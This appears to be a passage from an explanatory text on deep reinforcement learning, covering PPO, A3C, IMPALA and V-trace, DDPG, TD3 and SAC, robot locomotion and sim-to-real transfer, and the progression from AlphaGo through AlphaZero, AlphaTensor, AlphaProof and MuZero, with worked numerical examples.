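Because the objective takes the minimum, a sample stops contributing to the gradient only once the policy has moved far enough in the direction that improves that sample's objective. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the gradient still pushes it back. Clipping doesn't strictly confine the policy, because updates on other samples can still push the ratio out of range.

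One round of PPO has several copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps, computes the advantages, and then makes several passes over the batch in small random portions. When the actor and critic share a network, the full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[L_t^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1\bigl(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\bigr)^2 + c_2\,H\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The second term trains the critic. The third rewards *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is, so that the agent doesn't settle on one action too early.

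Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. A clip of 0.2 scored 0.82, and clips of 0.1 and 0.3 scored 0.76 and 0.70. Without any limit the score was −0.39, because on one task training left the agent far worse than random. They also tried penalizing the KL divergence, doubling the penalty's strength when the policy moved too far and halving it when the policy moved too little. The best version of this penalty scored 0.74. Each setting had only three random seeds per task, so the small differences are weak evidence, but the failure without a limit is too large to be chance. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over all of training in 30, while ACER, an actor-critic method with a replay buffer, was best in 18. By the end of training, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO learned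 faster, but its main attraction was that it took only a few lines of code to add.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) has become one of the most popular on-policy algorithms, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). OpenAI used it to train OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO's clipped objective and develops an alternative.

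### Many players, one set of weights

On-policy methods can't use a large replay buffer, so they need another way to avoid learning from long runs of nearly identical frames. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had many copies of the agent play at the same time. One copy might be at the start of a game and another near the end, so together they produce the variety that DQN gets from replay. In their algorithm *A3C* (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), each copy plays a few steps, computes a gradient, and applies it to shared weights without waiting for the others.

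A3C trained for four days on 16 processor cores, with no graphics processor, and reached a mean human-normalised score of 623 percent over 57 Atari games. DQN with prioritised replay had reached 464 percent after eight days on a graphics processor. However, a few games with very high percentages dominate the mean, and A3C's median was lower, at 113 percent compared with 128 percent for prioritised DQN. A3C was therefore not ahead on a typical game, though it used cheaper hardware for half the time. Going from one thread to 16 made A3C 12.5 times faster. The same network design also learned to explore random 3D mazes from the screen image, and A3C found good solutions to simulated motor-control tasks in under a day.

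A3C's workers exchange gradients, and each must compute its own. DeepMind's *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) separates playing from learning, as Ape-X does. Its *actors* send their recorded steps to a central *learner*, which computes all the updates in large batches on a graphics processor. In tests, IMPALA handled 250,000 frames a second, or 21 billion a day, with 500 processors and one graphics card. A3C reached about 50,000 frames a second on 200 processors, so IMPALA was roughly twice as fast per processor. On a single machine, A3C managed between 6,500 and 9,000 frames a second, but that machine had only 64 processors.

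By the time a recording reaches the learner, the learner has updated the policy several times, so the data come from an older policy $\mu$ rather than the current policy $\pi$. The standard correction, *importance sampling*, weights each step by $\pi(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$, so actions count for more if the current policy is more likely to choose them than the old one was. Over several steps these weights multiply, and ten steps with a ratio of 2 give a weight of 1,024. A few episodes with very large weights would then dominate the update.

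IMPALA's correction, *V-trace*, cuts the weights off at a maximum. The critic's target for state $s_t$ is

$$v_t = V(s_t) + \bar\rho_t\,\delta_t + \gamma\,\bar c_t\,\bigl(v_{t+1} - V(s_{t+1})\bigr),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the ordinary TD error, and $\bar\rho_t$ and $\bar c_t$ are the ratio $\pi/\mu$ with a cap on each. Espeholt and colleagues set both caps to 1. If the current policy is half as likely as the old one to choose the recorded action, the TD error counts for half. If it is nine times as likely, the error counts once and not nine times. When the two policies are the same, both weights are 1 and the target is the ordinary multi-step return.

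The cap on $\bar c_t$ determines how quickly later surprises change the value estimates of earlier states, but doesn't affect what the critic eventually learns. The cap on $\bar\rho_t$ makes the critic learn the value of a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one. Espeholt and colleagues accepted this bias to reduce noise, and a cap of 1 worked better than 10 or 100.

They also tested training without the correction on five tasks in 3D environments. In a laser-tag game, the average return was 31.3 with V-trace and 5.0 with no correction. When half of each batch came from a replay buffer, which makes the data even more stale, the average return was 34.5 with V-trace and 2.8 without correction. A simpler correction that weights only the current step did about as well as V-trace on fresh data, but with replay it did worse on four of the five tasks.

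This speed made it practical to train one network on many tasks. On DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D worlds, IMPALA's best agent averaged 49.4 percent of the human score, with each task capped at 100 percent, while A3C averaged 23.8 percent. IMPALA needed about 10 hours to match what A3C reached in seven and a half days. The best agent's settings were tuned automatically during training. Without that tuning, a single network for all 30 tasks scored 46.5 percent and 30 separate networks averaged 44.5 percent, which suggests that practice on one task helped on others. On Atari, where DQN had needed a new network for each game, one IMPALA network played all 57 games with a median score of 59.7 percent. Separate networks did much better on Atari, with a mean score of 958 percent compared with 177 percent for the shared network.

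### When actions are not a list

A policy network needs little change to handle continuous actions. For each joint it outputs the mean of a bell curve, and the agent draws a torque from that curve. A3C, TRPO and PPO all work this way. Q-learning is harder to apply because its target contains a maximum over all actions. Even if each torque is limited to three levels, a body with ten motors has 59,049 possible actions, and with ten levels it has ten billion.

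*DDPG* (deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2015, trains a second network to find the maximum. The actor $\mu_\theta(s)$ outputs a single action, and the critic $Q(s,a)$ takes that action as an input. Because the critic is a neural network, the algorithm can compute how its estimate would change if the action changed slightly, and adjusts the actor accordingly:

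$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)\Bigr].$$

If the critic's estimate rises with more torque at the knee, training increases the actor's output for the knee. The rest of the algorithm resembles DQN, with a replay buffer and target networks, but it explores by adding random noise to the actions.

DDPG inherits DQN's overestimation in a worse form, since the actor keeps moving towards whatever action the critic overrates. *TD3* (twin delayed DDPG), from Fujimoto and colleagues in 2018, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

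$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i\bigl(s',\ \mu(s') + \text{noise}\bigr),$$

where the actor and critics on the right are slowly updated copies. If the true value is 10 and each critic is equally likely to estimate 9 or 11, independently of the other, the lower of the two averages 9.5. This is also wrong, but an underestimate does less damage, because the actor has no reason to seek out an action that looks bad. The noise in the target makes the critic give similar values to similar actions, so that the actor can't exploit a narrow false peak. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, which gives their estimates time to settle.

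*Soft actor-critic* (SAC), published by Haarnoja and colleagues in the same year, keeps the two critics but returns to a random policy. It changes the goal of training itself, adding the policy's entropy to the reward at every step:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(r_t + \alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[\log \pi(a \mid s)\bigr].$$

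The critics' target changes to match, with the next action $a'$ drawn from the current policy:

$$y = r + \gamma\Bigl(\min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Bigr).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the objective rewards randomness. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the best policy under this objective takes the better action 73 percent of the time when $\alpha$ is 1, and almost always when $\alpha$ is 0.1. SAC counts entropy as part of the return, so the agent also learns to prefer states that leave it several good options, whereas PPO's entropy bonus only encourages randomness in the states the agent visits.

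### Learning to walk

Simulated bodies became the standard test for these methods. In 2015 Schulman and colleagues used TRPO with generalized advantage estimation to teach a two-legged 3D figure to run and to stand up from the floor. Networks with more than 10,000 weights turned the positions and speeds of the figure's parts directly into joint torques, whereas much earlier work relied on hand-designed movement patterns. Training used simulated experience equivalent to one to two weeks of real time.

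In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess and colleagues (2017) used distributed PPO with the adjustable KL penalty to train simulated walkers and humanoids on complicated terrain with a simple reward, mostly for moving forward. The agents faced hurdles, gaps, walls and uneven ground, and learned to jump, crouch and steer around obstacles without any separate reward for those skills. They learned faster on courses that grew harder along the way. The humanoids' gaits often looked odd, with wildly swinging arms, because the reward did not depend on how natural the movement looked.

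These experiments ran the physics on ordinary processors. By 2021 simulators could run it on the same graphics card that trained the network, which avoids copying data between processor and card. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) used PPO to train thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot at once on a single card. The robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about twenty, and the policy worked on the physical robot.

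### From the simulator to a real hand

A policy that works in simulation often fails on hardware, because the simulator gets friction, weight or motor delays slightly wrong and the policy has learned to depend on those errors. *Domain randomisation* varies these properties between training episodes, so the policy scores well only if it works across the whole range, which may include the hardware's real values.

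OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) took this furthest, using PPO to train a policy entirely in simulation to turn a cube's faces with a five-fingered robot hand. Training started in a single unvaried environment, and the computer widened the ranges of properties such as cube size and friction each time the policy performed well enough. The policy network had a memory, so it could adjust to the physics of each attempt as it went. A conventional solver chose which faces to turn, and the learned policy handled the cube.

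On the real hand, the best policy solved the cube 60 percent of the time when the scramble took 15 face rotations to undo, and 20 percent of the time for the hardest scrambles, which take 26. With ten trials per policy, 20 percent means two successes. Policies trained with fixed, hand-chosen ranges did far worse, which supports broad randomisation. The results demonstrate transfer from simulation, but the hand was not reliable, since it dropped the cube in most of the hard attempts.

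### Fast simulators and slow games

Parallel simulators generate steps so quickly that PPO's need for fresh data hardly matters, and PPO became the usual choice for training robots in them. In 2025, off-policy methods became competitive. *FastTD3*, by Seo and colleagues, combined TD3 with parallel simulation, very large batches and a distributional critic, and solved a range of simulated humanoid tasks in under three hours on one graphics card. A follow-up later that year, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, used fast versions of TD3 and SAC to train walking policies for real humanoids on a single consumer card.

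Commercial video games run much more slowly than research simulators. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl et al., 2026) describes how Electronic Arts trained the goalkeeper's positioning in its football game *EA SPORTS FC 25*. The agent had to learn inside the real game because it interacts with the game's other systems. Five copies of the game on one machine produced about 120 decisions a second in total, while modern research simulators reach thousands. The team chose SAC because it needs comparatively little data, but a training run still took up to four days, too long for a game that developers change daily. The team cut this to about 12 hours, short enough to run overnight, by using recorded data, training on selected scenarios, and making more updates per step with occasional resets of the network.

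The finished network has about 300,000 weights and must choose each action within 200 microseconds on the weakest console. By the company's own measurements, the goalkeeper saved 10 percent more shots than the hand-coded version, and playtesters found its movement more believable. When players find a trick that reliably beats it, the developers can retrain it on that situation in two to four hours, but each retraining raises the risk that it forgets something it learned earlier.

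## How did AlphaGo become AlphaZero?

The football goalkeeper has to act at once on its network's output, but a Go program has seconds or minutes to choose a move. It can use that time to look ahead, because the rules determine exactly which position each move leads to. AlphaGo and its successors combine this search with a learned policy and value function. Between 2015 and 2018, the DeepMind team that built them stopped training on human games and then removed most of what was specific to Go.

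No program can search every continuation in Go or chess. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, which gives roughly 10¹²³. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes two ways to reduce the search. A value function estimates who is winning, so the search can stop before the game ends, and a policy limits the search to moves worth considering.

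### How the search works

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one, over thousands of simulations. For each move $a$ in a position $s$, the program stores three numbers. The prior $P(s,a)$ is the probability the policy network assigns to the move. The visit count $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the move. $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of those simulations, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

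A simulation has four stages. In *selection*, it walks down the tree from the current position, always taking the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

This rule is called PUCT. Its second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves to which the policy gives a high probability and shrinks as a move is visited more. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight of the bonus. Suppose a position has two legal moves and 100 visits, and the constant is 1.

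| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.7 × 10 / 91 = 0.077 | 0.177 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.3 × 10 / 11 = 0.273 | 0.293 |

Move A has the higher prior and the better average, yet the next simulation takes B, because ten visits are weak evidence for rejecting it. If B's average stayed at 0.02, B would get nine visits in a row before the search returned to A. If those visits found a strong continuation, B's average would rise and the search would keep visiting B.

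When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, *expansion* adds a new position, and the policy network supplies priors for its moves. *Evaluation* then estimates who is winning there. AlphaGo averaged two estimates, one from its value network and one from a *rollout*, a quick game that a simple policy plays to the end. If the value network gives 0.3 and the rollout ends in a loss, the result is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35. Finally, *backup* includes this result in the average for every move on the path, reversing the sign at alternate moves because what is good for one player is bad for the other. When time runs out, the program plays the most visited move rather than the one with the highest average, because a few lucky simulations can produce a high average.

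### AlphaGo's networks

The team trained AlphaGo's first policy network to imitate strong human players, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet Go server. The network correctly predicted the human move in 57.0 percent of unseen positions, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier system. The rollout policy predicted only 24.2 percent of moves correctly, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the network took 3 milliseconds.

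Next, the team copied the policy network and improved the copy by self-play with the REINFORCE algorithm. The reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions so that it didn't learn to beat only its current version. After a day of training on 50 graphics cards, it won more than 80 percent of games against the original. Without any search, it won 85 percent of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

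The value network learned to predict the winner of games that this improved policy played against itself. An earlier attempt to train it on complete human games had failed. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same outcome, so the network memorised the games, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on a single position from each, which gave errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

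AlphaGo's search took its priors from the original policy, which imitated human players, because it worked better there than the stronger copy trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The stronger policy therefore influenced AlphaGo's play only through the value network. Even without rollouts, AlphaGo was stronger than every other Go program, but the version that combined rollouts with the value network won at least 95 percent of its games against versions that used only one of them.

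### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and two surprising moves

In October 2015 AlphaGo, running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics cards, played Fan Hui, the European champion. It won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace.

For the match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, the team enlarged the networks and trained the value network on games that AlphaGo played with its full search. AlphaGo won the first three games and the fifth. The second game became famous for its 37th move, a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the project, recalling that Go players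 suspected the operator had made a mistake. Silver credits the move with winning the game and calls it a clear case of computer creativity.

DeepMind put the chance that a human would have played move 37 at one in 10,000. PUCT makes such a move hard to find but doesn't exclude it. With the constant of 5 that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.05 after 10,000 simulations, and 0.5 after a million. Once the search has tried the move, the move's estimated value counts for more and more. Silver's claim of originality is therefore plausible. A policy that imitated people would almost never have played move 37, so AlphaGo's preference must have come from the search and its evaluations.

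The fourth game exposed the weakness of the same mechanism. AlphaGo was ahead until Lee's 78th move, which few had expected. The program failed to find the right continuation, and Lee won. Aja Huang of DeepMind later explained that AlphaGo's networks had not rated the move as likely. A search that gives few simulations to improbable moves can miss a strong one. In January 2017 a stronger version, *AlphaGo Master*, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. In May it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0.

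### AlphaGo Zero: the search as teacher

AlphaGo had learned from people how to choose its moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (*Nature*, October 2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced *AlphaGo Zero*, which learned from its own search instead. It started from random weights and received only the positions of the stones, without the hand-designed features that earlier versions used. It had one network with two outputs, a vector of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$, and it used no rollouts.

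During training, the program plays both sides and runs 1,600 simulations before each move. The share of visits that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the end of the game gives the outcome $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

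The first term pulls the predicted value towards the result of the game, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The third keeps the weights small, to prevent overfitting.

Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the search visits them 400 and 1,200 times. The search probabilities are then 0.25 and 0.75. The second term of the loss is 0.99, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the search probabilities. If the network valued the position at 0.1 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. After the update, the network gives a higher probability to the move the search visited more often. The next search starts from better priors and values, so it can find better moves.

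This cycle is a form of *policy iteration*, a classic method that alternates between two steps. *Policy evaluation* estimates the value function of the current policy, and *policy improvement* uses those values to choose better actions. In AlphaGo Zero, the search improves the policy because it usually chooses much stronger moves than the network alone, and the results of games played with the search provide the evaluation. The network is then trained to match the search's move choices and predict the game results. When values are exact and stored in a table, each round of policy iteration yields a policy at least as good as the last. AlphaGo Zero has no such guarantee because its neural network only approximates the search, though Silver and colleagues report that learning progressed smoothly.

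The program could settle into a narrow style of play, so it chose each of the first 30 moves of a training game at random, with probability proportional to the move's visits in the search. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the current position. Each new version had to win more than 55 percent of 400 games against the best previous version before it could generate training games.

### What the self-taught program achieved

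After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days, it beat that version by 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Seoul match, using 4 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) against its opponent's 48. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master. The table gives ratings on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

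| Version | Human games in training | Chips in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui match | Yes | 176 graphics cards | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol match | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, no search | No | – | 3,055 |

The last two rows differ by more than 2,000 points, so even after 40 days of training, the network alone had learned only part of how well it could play with search.

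To find out whether human games would have helped, the team trained an identical network to predict expert moves. This network learned faster at first and remained better at predicting both the moves and the results of professional games, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that predicting expert moves is a different skill from winning. It doesn't show that human games are harmful, since the network trained on them never went on to learn from self-play. The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping human data either, because the network also changed. In a separate test, switching to a *residual* network added over 600 Elo points to AlphaGo, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

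AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that Go players have refined over centuries, then abandoned some of them for its own variations. Silver says in the interview that professionals now study these variations. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

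The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds of searching per move. At 150 moves a game, that is about 3,400 days of searching, so more than a thousand searches must have been running at once. Training the network took 64 graphics cards and 19 processors.

### Removing what was specific to Go

AlphaGo Zero still relied on several properties of Go. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, so the program could turn each position into eight training examples. This doesn't work in chess, because pawns move only forwards and castling differs on the two sides of the board. Go games also end in a win or a loss, whereas many chess games are drawn.

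In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed these assumptions. Their program, *AlphaZero*, doesn't use symmetries, and its value output predicts the expected result, with a draw counting as 0. They also dropped the contest between old and new versions, so the latest network always generates the training games. The search settings are the same for all games, apart from the exploration noise, which depends on the typical number of legal moves. The rules and the encoding of the board and moves are still specific to each game. For chess, the network's output covers 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probability of illegal ones to zero.

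The algorithm is general, but the team trained a separate network for each game. Plaat points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

Chess was a hard test because its programs were already far better than people. The leading program, Stockfish, used *alpha-beta search*, which assumes best play by both sides and skips any line that cannot affect the final choice. It scored positions by a weighted sum of features, such as material and king safety, which experts had designed and tuned over many years. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish.

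Silver and colleagues suggest that a neural network might work better with MCTS than with alpha-beta because MCTS averages over many of the network's estimates, so their errors tend to cancel. Alpha-beta passes the best value for each side up the tree, which can carry the largest error to the top. The same bias inflates the maximum in Q-learning.

### The matches with Stockfish and Elmo

AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish after four hours of training, and Elmo, the 2017 world champion program in shogi (Japanese chess), after about two. Training was this fast because 5,000 TPUs generated games in parallel. Self-play for the full nine hours of chess training used about five years of TPU time.

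The preprint reported a 100-game match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish without losing a game. Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its routines for spending more time on critical positions. Tord Romstad, one of its developers, added that the Stockfish version was a year old and had far too little memory for the number of processor threads it ran. Others pointed out that it had no opening book, a store of prepared opening moves.

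The final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018), reported a new match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

| Opponent | Preprint, 2017 (100 games) | *Science*, 2018 |
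|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% wins |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version (Go) | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% wins |

If a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero's score against Stockfish fell from 64 percent to 57 percent. The critics were probably right that the first match had exaggerated the gap, but AlphaZero still won. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, and it even won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The hardware was still unequal, since Stockfish couldn't use TPUs. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test.

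Other developers rebuilt AlphaZero as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns from self-play games on volunteers' computers. For a time it was about as strong as Stockfish. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network called NNUE to evaluate positions. The network is small and recalculates only what has changed after each move, so it runs fast enough on an ordinary processor to be used in alpha-beta search. Stockfish has since pulled ahead of Leela. AlphaZero's lasting effect on chess engines was thus to help discredit handcrafted evaluation, but alpha-beta search survived. In Go, programs like AlphaZero remain far above professional level, although in 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat one by exploiting a blind spot.

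### What the method requires

AlphaZero started without human games, but it was given the exact rules. Its search uses them at every step to compute the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of a game. Small errors in a simulator would mislead the search more the deeper it went. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learns its own model instead.

The method also needs perfect information, because the search starts from a known position. A poker player can't see the opponent's cards and so doesn't know the full position. Finally, every training game must end in a result that a computer can score without human judgement.

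Few practical problems meet all three conditions. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested that similar techniques might work for protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted protein structures with great accuracy, but it learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already determined, not from self-play.

### Turning mathematics into a game

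Mathematics fits the conditions better, because a computer can check a calculation or a formal proof exactly. DeepMind's *AlphaTensor* (2022) searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. Applying his method twice to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

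AlphaTensor treats the search for such a method as a game for one player. The position is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication task. On each move the player chooses three vectors, and the program subtracts their product from the array. Each move corresponds to one multiplication in the finished method and brings a reward of −1, so the player earns the highest return by reducing the array to zeros in the fewest moves. Ordinary arithmetic serves as the simulator, and an array of zeros proves that the method is correct. The possible moves are far too numerous to list, so the network proposes a sample and the search covers only those.

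AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but this method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the count for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs, found a method with 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers.

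AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, applies AlphaZero's approach to mathematical proofs. It works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step. The position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a proof step. Lean either rejects the step or computes what remains to be proved, and the game ends when nothing remains. Unlike a move in Go, a proof step can split a statement into several parts, all of which the program must then prove.

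A Go program can play endless new games from one starting position, but a theorem prover needs new problems. The AlphaProof team used a language model to translate informal problems into many millions of Lean statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof started with a pretrained network. For a hard problem, it generates many variants of the statement and trains further on those before returning to the original.

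At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days of computation, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, working from the problems in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

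## How can an agent plan without being told the rules?

AlphaZero's search relies on the exact rules of the game, but an Atari agent gets only the screen and the score. Researchers had already trained networks to predict the next screen image and used those predictions to plan. But planning image by image took too much computation, and the networks used most of their capacity on details that might not affect the game. The resulting agents performed much worse than model-free ones.

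Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the agent *MuZero* in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero keeps AlphaZero's tree search but runs it inside a learned model that never predicts an image.

### Three functions

The model consists of three neural networks that train together. The *representation* function $h$ turns recent observations into a *hidden state*, an array of numbers. The *dynamics* function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction* function $f$ gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position:

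$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k).$$

The superscript is the number of imagined steps, so $s^3$ is the hidden state after three actions that the agent has considered but not taken. In Atari the input is the last 32 colour frames and the actions that led to them. In chess it is the last 100 positions, because a draw can depend on what happened many moves earlier.

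Suppose an agent in a shooting game can move left, move right or fire, and the discount is 0.99. The representation function encodes the recent frames as $s^0$, the root of the tree. The first simulation tries moving left. The dynamics function predicts a reward of 0 and a new hidden state, and the prediction function gives that state a value of 4, so the estimated return for moving left is 0 + 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. A later simulation moves left again and then fires. The model predicts a reward of 1 and a value of 5 for the state that follows. The estimated return for firing is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so this simulation's estimate for moving left is 0 + 0.99 × 5.95 = 5.89. The average of the two estimates for moving left is 4.93.

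The search chooses actions with the PUCT rule, which needs values on a fixed scale, but Atari scores have no fixed range. MuZero therefore rescales each average using the smallest and largest values in the tree so far. If these were 2 and 8, the 4.93 would become 0.49. After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in a board game, the agent picks a real action according to the visit counts. The next search starts by encoding the agent's new observation, so errors in one search's predictions don't carry over to the next.

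### Training on five steps at a time

For each update, the algorithm draws a moment $t$ from the replay buffer, along with the five actions the agent took next. It encodes the observations at $t$, runs the dynamics function through those five actions, and compares the predictions at each step with what happened:

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{5}\bigl[\,l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k)\bigr] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

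Here $u$ is the observed reward. As in AlphaGo Zero, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ denotes the search probabilities and $z$ the game's result. In Atari, $z$ is instead a ten-step return that ends with the search's value estimate. The gradient flows back through the whole chain, so a wrong reward prediction at the fourth step adjusts the dynamics function at all four steps, as well as the representation function.

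### What the model can leave out

The hidden state only has to support correct predictions of reward, value and policy, because nothing in this loss compares it with the real state of the game. Suppose the four-cell corridor also has a lamp that flickers at random. A model that predicts images has to represent the lamp, while MuZero's model can ignore it because the lamp doesn't affect any reward.

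In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ of the state, the *Bellman operator* is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with $v$ in place of the value function:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(s,A) + \gamma\,v(S')\bigr].$$

A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ gives the same results:

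$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

As the two sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect one remains. For example, a single function that is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off would be enough to rule out a model that leaves out the lamp.

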